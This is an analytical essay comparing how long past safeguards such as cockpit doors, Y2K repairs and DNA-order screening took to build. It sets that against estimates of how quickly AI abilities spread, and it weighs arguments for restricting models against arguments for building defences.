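The year 2000 problem was unusually well suited to prevention. Everyone knew the date, and a company could test its systems by setting the clock forward. A firm whose billing failed would lose its own money, and US regulators made listed companies report on their preparations. An AI-enabled attack has no known date, but running a mock attack is roughly like setting the clock forward. Many DNA manufacturers also acted early and began screening orders without any known attack using synthetic DNA, although coverage remains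 patchy.

Institutions sometimes invest in safeguards before attacks become frequent. Airlines fitted cockpit doors after a single day of attacks, shops bought card readers because a contract set a date, and companies repaired software before anything had failed. In each case, doing nothing would have had definite consequences for somebody. Frequent attacks are one source of such consequences, and may be the usual one for frauds that each firm suffers alone.

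### How long the building took, and how long the warning lasts

| Safeguard | What set it off | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cockpit doors | One severe attack, then a law | September 2001 to April 2003 | 19 months |
| US screening of DNA for federally funded buyers | Fear of misuse, then government policy | April 2024 to October 2027 (planned) | 3½ years |
| Year 2000 repairs | A known date | 1993 to the end of 1999 | About 6 years |
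| UK payee-name check | A regulator's orders | December 2017 to October 2024 | Almost 7 years |
| US chip card readers, including petrol pumps | A liability shift | August 2011 to April 2021 | Nearly 10 years |

The periods start from different events, such as an attack, a warning or a published plan, so small differences between them mean little. Airlines were the quickest, probably because there were few of them, the FAA already regulated them all, and part of the design already existed. The slow cases needed thousands of separate organisations to change equipment that had to work together.

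Defenders usually have less time than that before an AI developer's competitors catch up. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, argues that the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, but any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, quickly gets cheaper to match once somebody has reached it. Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

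Estimates of the buffer depend on what counts as spread. Toner wrote that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Later in 2025, the research group Epoch AI put that gap at 6 to 12 months, judging by benchmarks, which may overstate small models' abilities because developers tune them for such tests. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few months, from their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, uses a looser standard that counts an ability as available once the public can download a comparable model or pay to use one.

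No safeguard in the table took only a few months, and only the cockpit doors took two years or less. The measures that can be in place that quickly are ones a single organisation can adopt alone, such as call-backs, a second login factor, or taking a pump controller off the internet. Work on anything that needs a national system has to start before the dangerous ability exists, based on a forecast.

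DNA screening may come too late. Toner argued that the buffer for one biological threat had already begun, because OpenAI had said in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, more than two and a half years after that statement, and even then will cover only buyers with federal funding. Even on the longer of Toner's and Epoch's estimates of how long such abilities take to spread, this one would have spread before the policy took full effect.

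Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back models with new abilities for a while, as they often do already, and researchers can get better at forecasting which abilities are coming. The end of the buffer is only the earliest time at which many people could attack, because most criminals still need a way to profit and a would-be bioterrorist still needs a laboratory. This extra time helps more against fraud, where defenders can recover from the first few cases, than against a pandemic.

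### Restrict the models or build the defences

Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour building defences, argue that governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They therefore expect any ban on spreading models to grow more intrusive as the models get cheaper. It might start by blocking the release of one model and end by requiring licences for research and limiting where researchers may work. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software on similar grounds, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also think restrictions are brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them before the defences were built.

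Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. For years these tools have found some kinds of flaw far faster than people can, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them and became their main users. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once knocked leading websites offline. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

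Others would restrict access indefinitely. Toner describes the plan of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard their models against theft, and the models to resist misuse. They argue that some attacks could kill thousands or millions of people, so even one success would be too many. The best evidence for this side comes from the studies of floods, breaches and hijackings, which show that people learn from the first disaster and build slowly even when they know what to build.

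The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, argues against giving low priority to risks that nobody can yet confirm. It cites early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the growth in COVID-19 cases and others pointed out that most feared epidemics fizzle. Waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading a technology widely makes governments better able to respond. After a terrorist attack, it argues, officials could tighten financial sanctions more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

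Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders now, so the COVID-19 example, though a good argument against waiting, doesn't count against their proposal. Stocking masks in 2019 would have helped a country and fit either side's advice. The AI Futures Project's warning that people may get "exactly one chance" is more about AI that is itself dangerous than about people who use AI as a weapon. It still applies in part to an engineered pandemic, where the first attack could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it.

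How much a delay helps depends on how long the safeguard takes to build. Suppose a country has a 0.5% chance each month of a catastrophic attack, from the day an ability spreads until a safeguard is in place. If the safeguard takes 19 months to build, the chance of an attack in that time is 9.1%. Delaying the ability's spread by six months cuts that to 6.3%, if work on the safeguard continues. If the safeguard takes seven years, the same delay lowers the chance only from 34.4% to 32.4%. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any small monthly risk. A short restriction helps most when the defences are nearly ready, and it does little for a government that isn't building them.

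The positions are closer than the essays' titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Toner favours delaying the spread of new abilities for a limited period and objects mainly to trying to stop it permanently. The AI Futures Project calls its opponents about 75% allies. Toner is also pessimistic about getting defences built if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.
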